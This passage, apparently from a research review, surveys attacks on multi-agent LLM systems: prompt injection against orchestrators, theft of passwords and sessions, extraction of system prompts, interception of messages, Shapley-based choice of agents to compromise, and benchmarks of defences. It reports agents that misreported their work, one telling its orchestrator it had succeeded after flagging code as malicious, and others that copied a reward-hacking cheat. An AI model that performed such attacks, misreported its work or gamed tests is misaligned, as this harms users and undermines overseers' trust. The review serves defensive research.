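The paper's main result is that a malicious web page succeeds 45% to 64% of the time, averaged over models. But the published averages for AutoGen do not match the individual model results in the same rows. They match the results for malicious files on the user's computer, so the two sets of averages were probably swapped. Averages recalculated from the individual model results range from about 49% to 77%. Results also vary widely between models. MetaGPT ran the program in 90% of runs with GPT-4o and in 2% with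 Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Triedman and colleagues compared these rates with two others. When the user openly asked for the malicious program, GPT-4o never ran it and refused in 72% of runs. It did run the program in most trials when the request looked like a way to fix an error, so a model's refusals in a chat are poor evidence of what it will do inside such a system. Three texts from earlier work on indirect prompt injection succeeded in at most 1% of runs. They conclude that they have found a different class of attack, although NIST's broader definition of indirect prompt injection covers both. The experiment shows that a text written to exploit an orchestrator works far better than three older texts that were not.

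The experiment doesn't show whether dividing the work among agents made the attack easier, because nobody gave the same page to a single agent with the same tools. Some of the logs suggest it did. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but told the orchestrator it had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered the coding agent to run the program.

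Success rates varied widely with small changes to the attacker's route or goal. When the web page contained the program, so that the system had nothing to download, the average against AutoGen fell to about 20%. On Crew AI with GPT-4o, a web page that tried to steal the user's data succeeded in 27% of runs, compared with 62% for remote control. An attacker who already had a file on the user's computer did much worse against MetaGPT, succeeding in 2% or 3% of runs, although Triedman and colleagues regard this as the stronger position. All the rates also depend on the agent being able to run code without approval. If the user had to approve each program, they would have a chance to stop the attack, though they would see the same false error report.

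### The same kind of attacker against newer models

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) tested four later models and added the missing comparison with a single agent. They gave the same tasks to one agent with every tool and to a team of seven agents built in Crew AI. In the team, one agent sorts the requests, one holds the user's passwords and five specialise in areas such as shopping or files. The attacker controls only web content.

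In the first attack, an email links to a shop whose page imitates Amazon's login form, and the attacker wins if the system submits the user's stored Amazon password. The second attack is closer to Triedman and colleagues' attack. A purchase fails with an error message, and a forum post recommends a "fix" that sends the user's login session to the attacker. The table gives success rates in percent, with 36 runs per entry.

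| Model | Password: one agent | Password: team | Session: one agent | Session: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 100 | 6 | 58 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 92 | 75 | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 69 | 58 | 67 |

Newer models did not remove the problem. Dividing the work among agents made the largest difference where a single agent would have resisted. Without added safeguards, GPT-5.4 leaked the password in none of 12 runs as a single agent and in 11 of 12 as a team. In the team, the agent that held the passwords saw only another agent's request for the Amazon login, not the email that had started the chain.

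GPT-5.2 seems to be an exception because its team lost fewer sessions than its single agent, but the team was safer mainly because it was worse at its tasks. Malla and Siby read the logs and found that in 22 of the 26 failed attacks on the GPT teams, the attack failed because an agent wrongly decided that it lacked a tool.

The user's instructions helped the attacker in both tests. In the first, the user told the system to follow the link. In the second, the user told it to look online for fixes and apply them. A system asked only to make a purchase would probably encounter the forum post less often.

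Malla and Siby's third attack requires more than one agent. Instructions on two websites direct the agents to hand a task back and forth until the software crashes. This worked in 58% to 100% of runs without safeguards on three of the models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually detected the attack and stopped. The crash results from how CrewAI handles an unanswered delegation, so a framework that handles it differently might waste time without crashing.

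Researchers now list misdirecting an orchestrator among the standard threats. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) calls this routing manipulation and gives the example of an injected instruction that sends legally sensitive work to a coding agent with no compliance rules. On the paper's six-agent system, a related attack that redefined the task midway succeeded in 16% of attempts, well below most of the rates above.

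### Copying a system's design through its public interface

An ordinary user, unlike the owner of a web page, sees the system's answers. *MASLeak* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes an attack that uses these answers to extract the system's design. The attacker knows roughly what the system is for, sends requests to its first agent and reads the output of its last. The aim is to learn each agent's instructions and tools, the number of agents and the connections between them, which would be enough for a competitor to build a copy. The 2025 version, *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describes the experiments in detail.

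The attacker cannot address the agents in the middle, so the request has to travel like a computer worm. It asks each agent to add its own details to a form, repeat the whole request and pass everything on. For any one agent, the chance of success is

P(extract) = P(the request reaches the agent) × P(the agent reveals its details) × P(the details survive to the final output).

If each of the three chances were 90%, the attack would succeed about 73% of the time. Older methods for extracting a single model's instructions focus on the second of these chances. Even after Wang and colleagues gave these methods simple ways to spread, they scored between 1% and 9% on a combined measure of everything extracted, compared with 74% for the new attack.

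The main tests used 810 artificial systems for software, finance and medicine, each with three to six agents. The headline attack success rates are 87% for prompts and task instructions and 92% for architecture "in most cases". The 87% matches the average similarity between the extracted texts and the originals when GPT-4o ran the agents, so it does not mean that 87% of attacks succeeded. For the other three models, the average similarity was between 74% and 78%. The averages ranged from about 59% to 76% on the stricter test of whether the extracted text contained the original word for word. Partial copies could still be valuable to a competitor.

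The attack also worked on applications outside the artificial set. Its combined score was 79% on ten published Crew AI applications and 81% on ten applications on Coze, a commercial hosting platform. Wang and colleagues ran the Crew AI applications on their own machines. Doctoral students built the Coze applications for the study, because outsiders cannot check a prompt extracted from a company's product against the secret original. The results therefore show that a commercial platform did not stop the attack, but not how well commercial developers protect their own products.

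Most attacks needed fewer than ten requests, so a limit on requests would have to be very strict to help. Telling agents to resist changes to their instructions reduced the similarity for agents' prompts only from about 76% to 66%. Changing what each agent and the user can see would probably help more. In all the test systems, work moves in one direction, and each agent reads what the previous one wrote. In the office assistant, by contrast, the orchestrator writes a new instruction for each specialist, so the user's original request might never reach the database agent. If a system returned only a booking number, the attacker would not receive the extracted details. In either case, one of the three probabilities would fall towards zero, however readily the agents disclosed their details.

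### Rewriting messages on their way to an agent

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a more privileged attacker, who sits between the agents and can read and manipulate every message to one chosen agent, the victim. The attacker knows the task but not which models the agents use or how they are connected, and cannot change any agent. A separate language model reads each intercepted message, writes an instruction suited to the victim's role, and revises its next instruction as the conversation develops. This makes the attack adaptive, unlike those of Triedman and colleagues, which use fixed texts.

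He et al. tested attacks with two goals on systems that used GPT-4o. One goal was to make the system refuse every request, and the other was to change its output in a specific way, for example to a wrong multiple-choice answer or a program with an extra function that scans the user's folders. Success rates ranged from 41% to 99% across four topologies, two frameworks and four sets of tasks.

The position of the intercepted agent accounts for much of that range. On biology questions in AutoGen, the attacker changed the answer in 93% of cases in a chain. When three agents could all talk to one another and the attacker intercepted messages to the second speaker, the rate was 44%. It rose to 95% when the attacker intercepted messages to the last speaker instead, because no other agent could object before the system settled on an answer.

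He et al. then attacked two systems that imitate software companies. In MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain with no checks, the attack succeeded in 76% to 100% of cases, whichever agent was the victim. In ChatDev, it succeeded in 45% to 69% of cases when the victim was the chief technology officer or the programmer, but never when the victim was the chief executive or the chief product officer. Intercepting only the chief executive's messages would therefore have missed ChatDev's vulnerability. ChatDev sets a goal and an expected output for each phase, which leaves little room for a malicious instruction before coding starts.

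The attack's wording also affected how many answers it changed. The least persuasive version changed 20% of the biology answers and the most persuasive changed 41%, with the same access to the same agent in a tree of agents.

#### Who could intercept the messages

He and colleagues justify their attacker by pointing to agents that run on different servers and communicate over networks open to eavesdropping. But most internet traffic now uses TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, and someone who taps an encrypted connection cannot read or usefully alter the messages. If all the agents run inside one program, there is no connection to tap, and an attacker who can alter that program's memory has little need to persuade the agents.

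The realistic candidates for an attacker are companies that handle the messages legitimately. *MIRROR* (2026) describes agents that communicate through outside gateways or message brokers, which decrypt the messages. The gateway has to read a message to deliver it, so it can also change it. Many developers reach language models through a router, a service that offers models from several providers at one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router decrypts each request and opens a new connection to the provider, so the agent cannot tell whether a reply is the provider's or the router's substitute.

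Some routers already abuse this position. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues of 428 widely available routers. The survey found that 9 routers inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused the credentials that passed through them. These are about 2% and 4% of the routers, though not necessarily of the traffic.

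Unlike He and colleagues' attacker, a dishonest router sits between an agent and its model. If every agent uses the same router, it can rewrite every agent's replies, so He and colleagues' results may understate what a router could do. A dishonest message broker is a closer match to their attacker, but the survey did not cover brokers.

If the agents signed their messages, a broker that altered one would invalidate the signature. The broker could still delay or delete messages, which might be enough to stop the service but not to insert a function into a program. *MIRROR* needs no signing keys because it compares copies of a message sent along several routes. This fails if one attacker controls most of the routes, and it gives no protection against a dishonest agent at either end.

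### Two agents that support each other's lies

The attacker in *MASTRIKE* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most access. It knows every agent's role and the connections between them, can read all messages, and can manipulate the behaviour of two agents. It also gives the system a harmful task, such as resetting a customer's bank password to one the attacker chose. The only agent it may not manipulate is the one with the tool that performs the harmful action, since controlling that agent would make the test trivial.

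Several agents check such a task before anything happens, so the attacker has to decide which two to control. Xu and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a group's success among its members. Here, an agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which compromising it raises the attack success rate, over all the orders in which the attacker could take over the agents.

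Suppose that three agents check a password reset. One verifies the customer's identity, one checks the device and one reviews recent activity on the account. A red team measures these success rates, which are invented for the example:

| Compromised agents | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Identity | 30% |
| Device | 30% |
| Activity | 0% |
| Identity and device | 40% |
| Identity and activity | 60% |
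| Device and activity | 30% |
| All three | 70% |

With three agents there are six possible orders. An agent comes first in two of them, second in two (once after each of the others) and last in two. Its gain when it comes first therefore has a weight of 1/3, its gain after each single colleague 1/6, and its gain after both colleagues 1/3. In percentage points:

- Identity: 1/3 × 30 + 1/6 × (40 − 30) + 1/6 × (60 − 0) + 1/3 × (70 − 30) = 35
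- Device: 1/3 × 30 + 1/6 × (40 − 30) + 1/6 × (30 − 0) + 1/3 × (70 − 60) = 20
- Activity: 1/3 × 0 + 1/6 × (60 − 30) + 1/6 × (30 − 30) + 1/3 × (70 − 40) = 15

The three values add up to 70%, the success rate with all three agents compromised. An attacker who chose the two agents with the highest values would compromise identity and device, and succeed 40% of the time. Compromising identity and activity would succeed 60% of the time. The activity agent achieves nothing alone, but it can withhold the warning that would contradict a false identity check.

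Xu and colleagues therefore calculate how much is gained by compromising each pair of agents together. For identity and activity, this is the pair's success rate minus the two separate rates, 60 − 30 − 0 = 30. The same calculation with the device agent already compromised gives 70 − 40 − 30 + 30 = 30, so the average is 30. For identity and device the average is −20, and for device and activity it is 0. Adding each pair's average to its two Shapley values gives a score of 35 + 15 + 30 = 80 for identity and activity, and 35 for each of the other pairs. The method picks the right pair, although the scores only rank the pairs and the 80 is not a success rate.

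Three agents form eight groups, and each additional agent doubles the number. Xu and colleagues measured all 64 groups in the finance system, which had six agents that the attacker could control. In their larger systems for software engineering and customer relations, they estimated the values from a sample. A language model then writes matching manipulations for the chosen pair, runs the attack, identifies what blocked it and tries again.

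With two compromised agents, the attack succeeded in 61.8% of tasks on Claude Opus 4.7, 55.6% on GPT-5.5 and 51.0% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four earlier methods averaged between 0% and 19.4%. Xu and colleagues refined their attacks only against Claude and reused them on the other two models, so attacks refined against GPT-5.5 or Gemini might do better. The gap between the new method and the old ones is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how much Shapley values contributed, because the new method also coordinates the agents' lies and learns from its failures. Any of these could account for part of the improvement.

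Attack success varied by type of task. On Claude, it ranged from 73% to 77% in software engineering and from 25% to 35% in customer relations. The lower rate may not mean that the customer-relations system is safer, because with no attacker present, the same model completed none of the legitimate deal-management tasks and 5% of the payment tasks.

Xu and colleagues adapted He and colleagues' interception attack, one of the four earlier methods, to their systems. Its success rate was 0% on all three models in every category. The models were newer, several agents checked each action, and an attack succeeded only if the system used a forbidden tool. Any of these differences could explain the result, so it does not show that interception no longer works. But the earlier rates of 41% to 99% against GPT-4o do not predict how well the technique works against a current system with independent checks.

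The most important assumption in Xu and colleagues' study is that the attacker can choose which agent to compromise. Most agents had Shapley values close to zero, and the important ones changed from task to task. A dishonest supplier of one particular agent cannot pick a more useful one, so it might achieve nothing. An attacker without access to the messages between agents would also find it harder to learn why an attempt failed.

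### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Agents can also lead one another to misbehave when nobody is attacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Vaid instructed them to report any task they could not complete and not to write code just to satisfy a test. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on GPT-5.6-luna.

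When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any submissions to read. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the teams' instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The first-round cheating therefore came from how the task was described, not from being in a team.

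In the next round, 94% of the agents that could see a cheat marked as accepted cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Nobody had planted these cheats, but in later experiments Vaid planted the first one to vary a single detail at a time. When a note added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat but left it in the record, where it still showed other agents how to pass the test, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated.

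Cheating spread less reliably across larger groups and new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater led to a cheating rate of 30% after three more rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The choice of model mattered even more. In all 84 runs where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often agents would copy other misconduct, such as a colleague's improper payment.

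The first round shows why an attack success rate needs a comparison with the same system when nobody attacks it. Suppose a red team controls one agent in such a team, submits a cheat and finds that 94% of the others cheat too. It might credit the whole 94% to the attack, although a third of the agents would have cheated without it. The comparison matters more for faults that also arise in ordinary work than for stolen passwords, which agents seldom send to strangers unprompted.

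### Privilege and reported severity

The table sets the main results side by side, from the least access to the most.

| Study | What the attacker has | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaid | Nothing (no attacker) | An agent cheats on a test | 33% in the first round |
| Triedman and colleagues | A web page | The system runs a malicious program | 45–64% as published |
| Malla and Siby | Web pages and an email | The user's password reaches the attacker | 69–100% for teams |
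| Wang and colleagues | A user account | Extracted prompts resemble the originals | 87% average similarity |
| He and colleagues | The messages to one agent | The output follows the attacker's goal | 41–99% |
| Xu and colleagues | Two agents and sight of all messages | The system uses a forbidden tool | 51–62% |

The most privileged attacker, who controls two agents, has one of the lower success rates, and the owner of a few web pages has one of the highest. These rates are a poor measure of what privilege is worth, because researchers choose goals that their attacker cannot reach trivially, so stronger attackers get harder goals. Xu and colleagues designed tasks that several agents had to approve and put the most useful agent off limits, whereas Malla and Siby's users told the system to follow the attacker's link. Success rates from such different tests would tend towards the middle of the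 scale even if privilege made an enormous difference.

Comparisons within one study are better evidence because the system and the goal stay the same. They show that where an attacker has access can matter more than how much access it has. In the study by He and colleagues, the attacker always controlled the messages to one agent, yet its success rate in ChatDev ranged from 0% to 69%. More access helps an attacker who can use it well. The attack by Xu and colleagues succeeded more often with more compromised agents, whereas some older methods did worse because the agents contradicted one another.

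An attacker can also gain privilege during an attack. After extracting a system's design, the user in Wang and colleagues' study would know much of what the attacker in Xu and colleagues' study knew at the start, but would not control any agent. A threat model that fixes the attacker's knowledge at "none" for the whole test would leave out this change. Some evaluations cover more than one attacker position. Yang and colleagues' audit of 44 evaluations lists a case study that includes a user, a member and an infrastructure attacker. Such a study needs to report a separate rate for each.

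The harm an attack does and the number of people who could carry it out matter as much as its success rate. Extracting a prompt exposes a developer's trade secret, while running a malicious program can make a user lose everything on the computer. Anyone can publish a web page, but few people run a message broker, and fewer still control two of a bank's checking agents.

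## Benchmarks that test several adversaries or defences

A shared test bed lets researchers change the attacker or the defence while keeping the system, the tasks and the definition of success the same. For example, if the office assistant leaks clearly more often to a dishonest email agent than to a stranger who sends an email, the change of attacker is the likely reason. The same reasoning applies when researchers keep the attacker and add a defence.

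A shared test bed also lets researchers compare results task by task. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 50 tasks without a filter and on 14 with it. If the filter stopped the attack on six tasks and changed no other result, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because six random changes would all go in the same direction only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). The evidence would be much weaker if the filter stopped the attack on 16 tasks but the attack newly succeeded on ten others, even though the totals would be the same.

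### Leaks in messages and in final answers

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) contains 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. Each scenario gives the system a store of private data, typically 29 fields, and lists the few that the task requires, typically three. For example, an agent that schedules a medical appointment needs the patient's name and preferred times, but not the diagnosis. Any field outside the list counts as a leak if it appears in a channel that the researchers recorded. They ran the scenarios on five models, both with a single agent and with a coordinator and one worker, and obtained 4,979 usable traces, or records of what the agents wrote.

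In the two-agent system, private data reached the final answer in 27.2% of traces, shared memory in 46.7% and the messages between agents in 68.8%. The single agent leaked private data in its final answer in 43.2% of traces, so someone who read only the final answers would have judged the two-agent system safer. Every model leaked more in messages than in final answers, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the lowest rates (28.1% in messages and 3.3% in final answers).

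In 41.7% of all traces, the final answer was clean but an internal channel leaked. Since 68.9% of traces leaked somewhere, a check of final answers would miss about 61% (41.7/68.9) of the traces with a leak. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss.

AgentLeak also has three adversary levels. Half the scenarios have no attacker. In a quarter, a weak attacker controls outside content such as web pages and documents. In the remaining quarter, a strong attacker controls a tool, a software dependency or an agent's role. The table gives the percentage of traces with a leak in each channel.

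| Adversary | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 69.3 | 46.4 |
| Weak | 28.4 | 70.6 | 48.2 |
| Strong | 26.8 | 66.3 | 45.9 |

The rates barely differ, and the strong attacker has the lowest rate in two of the three channels. El Yagoubi and colleagues nevertheless write that attacks push leakage well above its ordinary level. They compare the overall rate of 68.8% with a small test without attackers, in which 28% to 35% of runs leaked in messages. But 69.3% of the attack-free traces included in the overall rate also leaked, so attacks cannot explain the gap. The paper also reports that 80% of attacks succeeded, but it counts any leak during an attack as a success. Much of that leakage would probably have happened anyway, like the first-round cheating in Vaid's teams.

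The adversary levels make so little difference probably because the benchmark records whether a private field appeared in a channel, not whether the attacker obtained it. If a coordinator hands the worker the whole patient file by default, an attacker can add little to the count. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish oversharing inside a system from a breach in which data reaches an outsider, and say they mainly measure oversharing. Oversharing may break privacy law and gives a later intruder more to steal, but a benchmark that compares adversaries also has to check where the data ended up, as Naik and colleagues did.

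AgentLeak compares defences against data leaks. In a smaller set of attack-free scenarios, a filter on final answers reduced leaks in those answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leakage at 31%. AgentLeak's own prototype, which also filtered messages and memory, reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4% over 120 scenarios, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the lost tasks needed agents to share data legitimately. All these results come from one arrangement of two agents, and task success might fall further in a larger system.

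### Three ways into the same system

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, varied where the attacker enters the system. They built five systems of four agents each, for education, law, finance, healthcare and news, and ran six types of attack on each, with ten cases per type. They added 100 harmless tasks to the resulting 300 attack cases. The attacker always knows the agents' roles and tools but not the internals of their models.

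The attacks target the prompt, the environment or the agents themselves. An attacker can change the prompt by adding an instruction to the user's request or pretending that the request comes from somebody in authority. An attacker can use the environment by planting an instruction in content that the agents read. An attacker can also rewrite the instructions of one or more agents, which then produce nonsense, contradict each other or work together against the rest.

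Kavathekar and colleagues tested ten models in three configurations of the AutoGen framework and most of them in two configurations of Crew AI. The table shows the percentage success rate in AutoGen of one attack from each surface, averaged over the ten models.

| Attack | Orchestrator directs the agents | Agents take fixed turns | Agents choose who goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: instruction added to the request | 82 | 79 | 68 |
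| Environment: instruction in content the agents read | 27 | 56 | 52 |
| Agent: one member produces false or senseless output | 44 | 47 | 47 |

On average, the system with an orchestrator was the most vulnerable of the three to malicious instructions in the user's request and the least vulnerable to those in content that agents read. A company that tested only for malicious users might therefore reject the orchestrator, even though it was the best choice against outsiders. Results varied widely between models. With an orchestrator, instructions planted in content succeeded in 4% of cases on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 58% on DeepSeek-R1-32B. The Gemini figure is low partly because the system was weak, completing only 21% of the harmless tasks. All ten models are old by the standards of late 2026.

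Comparing attacks within a column is less reliable because the condition for success depends on the attack. An injected instruction succeeds when an agent calls a harmful tool that the researchers supply with the attack. When two agents contradict each other, an unfinished task can count as a success for the attacker. But GPT-4 finished only 31% of the harmless tasks when its agents took fixed turns, so some tasks would have gone unfinished even without an attacker.

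TAMAS also has a combined score for safety and usefulness. Its published values match the harmonic mean of a safety score S and benign task success P:

E = 2SP / (S + P).

For GPT-4o with AutoGen's orchestrator, S is 36.5 and P is 79, so their harmonic mean, E, is about 50. The harmonic mean is useful because a system that refuses everything, with an S of 100 and a P of 0, gets an E of 0. But the safety score, S, pools the different attacks, which hides the contrast between 82% and 27% in the table. A company that mainly fears outsiders would learn more from the separate rates.

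### An attacker that negotiates

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tests an assistant that plans a trip, a house purchase or insurance for its user by talking to a service provider's agent, which is the adversary. This agent is an external attacker because it can affect the assistant only through the conversation, but unlike a malicious web page, it can read and respond to the assistant's replies.

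The benchmark has 12 fictional users and 864 attacks. Of these, 611 seek private information and 253 try to make the assistant act against the user's wishes, for instance by cancelling a medical appointment or buying unwanted extras. The requests sound relevant to the task. For example, an estate agent may reasonably ask whether a buyer needs a guest room, and then ask who visits and how often. The assistant has to give the general requirement but withhold the details, which is harder than blocking a list of forbidden fields.

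In travel planning, Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed the targeted information in 56% of the privacy attacks, but only 4% of the attacks on its actions succeeded. GPT-5's rates were 89% and 55%. The attacker had the same access in both kinds of attack, so a threat model that specified only the attacker's position would omit the type of attack, which is the main reason for the difference in Claude's results.

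Gomaa and colleagues conclude that stronger models leak more. GPT-5 completed 97% of the required parts of its travel plans, while Claude Haiku 3.5 completed 65% and leaked in 33% of the privacy attacks. But Claude Sonnet 4 completed 95% and leaked far less often than GPT-5, so an assistant can disclose less and still be about as useful. Instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to consider whether each disclosure was necessary reduced its leakage from 67% to 44%.

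These figures may understate how often a more persistent malicious agent would succeed, because the researchers told the agent to give up after a few turns if the assistant resisted. They may also overstate the effect of the attack, since a talkative assistant might have volunteered some of the same details to an honest service agent, and the main results include no such agent for comparison.

### ORBIT and its six layers

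Researchers can change the attacker in AgentLeak, TAMAS and ConVerse, but each benchmark has its own agents, tasks and scoring rules. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) is a framework in which researchers can vary the attacker, the defence and the architecture separately. It is open source and extends Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. Much of the same team had earlier compared misuse across thirteen configurations.

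An experiment in ORBIT combines one choice from each of six layers. The right-hand column shows possible choices for the office assistant.

| Layer | What the researcher chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Agents, models, tools, topology and what each agent sees of the others' work | Three agents in a star, with no shared history |
| Scenario | The task and the software environment | Payment reminders in a test copy of the mailbox |
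| Attack | The threat, and the attacker's knowledge, budget, persistence and access | A stranger who may send ten emails |
| Defence | The type of protection and where it acts | A warning in every agent's instructions |
| Execution | The order in which agents act | One tool call each, in rotation |
| Evaluation | The scoring and the checks on it | Whether a customer record left the company |

The framework supports four threat types: indirect prompt injection, misuse by a user, a compromised agent and collusion between agents. Its five scenario families are web browsing, coding, desktop work, customer service and cooperative allocation, in which agents divide up resources such as hospital appointments. Researchers can also run all or nearly all of these families without an attacker to see how much a defence impairs ordinary work.

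ORBIT's published experiments cover about 90 conditions. They include three of its four threats and four of its five families, leaving out indirect prompt injection and customer service.

#### Counting how far an attack spreads

ORBIT scores every agent as well as the whole system. A language model acting as judge gives agent i a compromise score Cᵢ of 0 if the agent refused the attack, 0.5 if it planned steps towards the attacker's goal without carrying them out, and 1 if it took harmful actions. For a run with n agents, propagation depth is the average of these scores:

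PD = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n.

Attack success (AS) is 1 if at least one agent has a score of 1, and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is the average of AS over all runs.

Suppose the office assistant gains a fourth agent, which files documents. In one run, the orchestrator plans a leak (0.5), the database agent retrieves the records for the attacker (1), and the email and filing agents refuse (0 each). Propagation depth is (0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375, and attack success is 1. In another run, all four agents plan their part but none acts, so propagation depth is 0.5 and attack success is 0. Over the two runs, the attack success rate is 50% and the mean propagation depth is about 0.44. Both metrics are needed, because the attack spread further in the run where it failed.

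Propagation depth also depends on the number of agents in the system. If the company added four agents that took no part in the attack, the first run's depth would fall from 0.375 to about 0.19, even though the attacker did the same harm. The measure is therefore safest for comparing attacks or defences on the same set of agents.

The formula for attack success does not match all of the published results. An attack succeeds under the formula if the model takes even one harmful action, but in the browser tests Hagag and colleagues counted only completed harmful tasks, as in their earlier study. With no defence, Qwen3-235B completed the harmful task in 36% of runs and took harmful actions without completing it in another 41%. The published success rate is 36%, while the formula would give 77%. Anyone who adds a new defence to the framework should check which rule produced the baseline.

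#### Defences that work against one attack

Hagag and colleagues tested four defences. One adds a security warning to each agent's instructions. The dual-LLM defence gives untrusted content to a model that has no tools, and passes only that model's summary to the model that can act. The other two use a cheaper model to score the agents' actions and block suspicious ones. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with 95% confidence intervals, for the warning and the dual-LLM defence.

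| Attack | Model | No defence | Warning | Dual-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User misuse in a browser | Qwen3-235B | 36 (27–46) | 7 (3–14) | 9 (5–16) |
| User requests for malicious code | GPT-4o | 11 (7–17) | 0 (0–2) | 9 (5–14) |
| Compromised agent in a coding team | GPT-5.4 | 72 (58–83) | 64 (50–76) | 48 (35–62) |

The warning cut browser misuse from 36% to 7%. With a compromised agent, the rate was 72% without the warning and 64% with it, and the intervals overlap widely. The smaller drop makes sense because a warning encourages an honest agent to refuse a harmful request, whereas a compromised agent has the harmful task in its own instructions. However, these last two conditions had only 50 tasks each. If we treat the runs as independent, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 26 points to a rise of 10, so the warning may still have helped a little.

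The dual-LLM defence barely changed the rate for malicious code. Its summaries can remove an instruction planted in a web page, but in this test the user's own request was the attack. The defence may have given partial protection against a compromised agent, where the rate fell from 72% to 48%. The paper does not mark this fall as significant, although by a standard test of two proportions a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in seventy times. The defence also lowered the agents' success rate on ordinary coding issues by 9.2 percentage points.

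The table does not isolate the effect of the attacker. Hagag and colleagues chose the most susceptible model for each scenario, because a defence can't help much if attacks already fail. The browser misuse and compromised agent scenarios therefore differ in model and task as well as attacker. They also differ in the wording of the warning, which names the type of attack the agents should expect.

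In the browser tests, GPT-4o judged the runs without a defence, and GPT-4.1 judged the rest. In a separate check, two judges agreed on 92.5% of decisions, so the change of judge is unlikely to explain a fall of 29 points, but it could explain a small difference.

In the study's cleanest comparison, which kept the model and the coding tasks the same, defences that judge actions one at a time worked well against a single compromised agent but gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded. Together, these results are good evidence that a company should retest a defence when the threat changes. They are weaker evidence about how much of the warning's failure was due to the attacker rather than the model or the task.

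### The case for shared infrastructure

Hagag and colleagues argue that the main obstacle in multi-agent security is a shortage of reusable test systems, and that researchers already have plenty of ideas about threats. To test a new defence, a researcher must usually build the agents, tasks, attacks and scoring first, and can't easily compare the result with anyone else's. Hagag and colleagues think this hinders defence research more than attack research because attacks carry over between systems more readily than defences do. In ORBIT, a researcher could write a new defence and run it against the existing attacks by editing a configuration file.

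Published work is consistent with this argument. Yang and colleagues found that only 16 of 44 evaluations of multi-agent security tested a defence. Running costs are also modest. Hagag and colleagues spent about $8,000 on all their experiments, including unreported runs, and needed no GPUs of their own. A typical set of 50 coding runs cost about $41.

Researchers already share some benchmarks. Kachuee and colleagues tested their defence on TAMAS, AgentLeak and another multi-agent benchmark, ACIArena. But they had to reconstruct Naik and colleagues' system, which is the kind of duplicated work that ORBIT could prevent.

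Even a reusable framework leaves an unmanageable number of possible conditions. Four threats, five scenario families, five defence settings (including none), four topologies and five levels of shared memory give 4 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 2,000 combinations, or 8,000 with four models. Some of these make no sense, such as sharing memory with a lone agent, but the roughly 90 conditions tested are only about 1% of the total. Testing all 8,000 at $41 each would cost about $330,000, which a large company could afford but few university groups could. Hagag and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a small part of the space and that their findings may not hold elsewhere in it.

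The attacks themselves are a more serious limit. ORBIT uses fixed attack texts, which, according to its paper, probably makes the defences look more effective than they are. A shared library could add to the problem, because developers who know the attacks can adjust a defence until it stops them. Hagag and colleagues recognise this risk of overfitting and hope that other researchers will keep adding new attacks. New attacks would help for a while, but once they were in the library, developers could adjust their defences to those too. More infrastructure would therefore make results easier to compare, but not necessarily better estimates of what a determined attacker could do.

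### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that defences usually look much weaker against an adaptive attacker than against fixed texts. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Two of the defences, like ORBIT's warning, worked by changing the text that a model receives. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The tests used single models and agents, so the figures do not apply directly to ORBIT, but they are a strong reason to doubt that its 7% would hold against a persistent user.

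Later work found the same pattern. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a fixed benchmark measures resistance to a known set of attacks, which readers then mistake for resistance to attackers. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), fixed attacks had low success rates against some defences, but adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50% against the same defences. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on a subset of 40 vulnerable ones.

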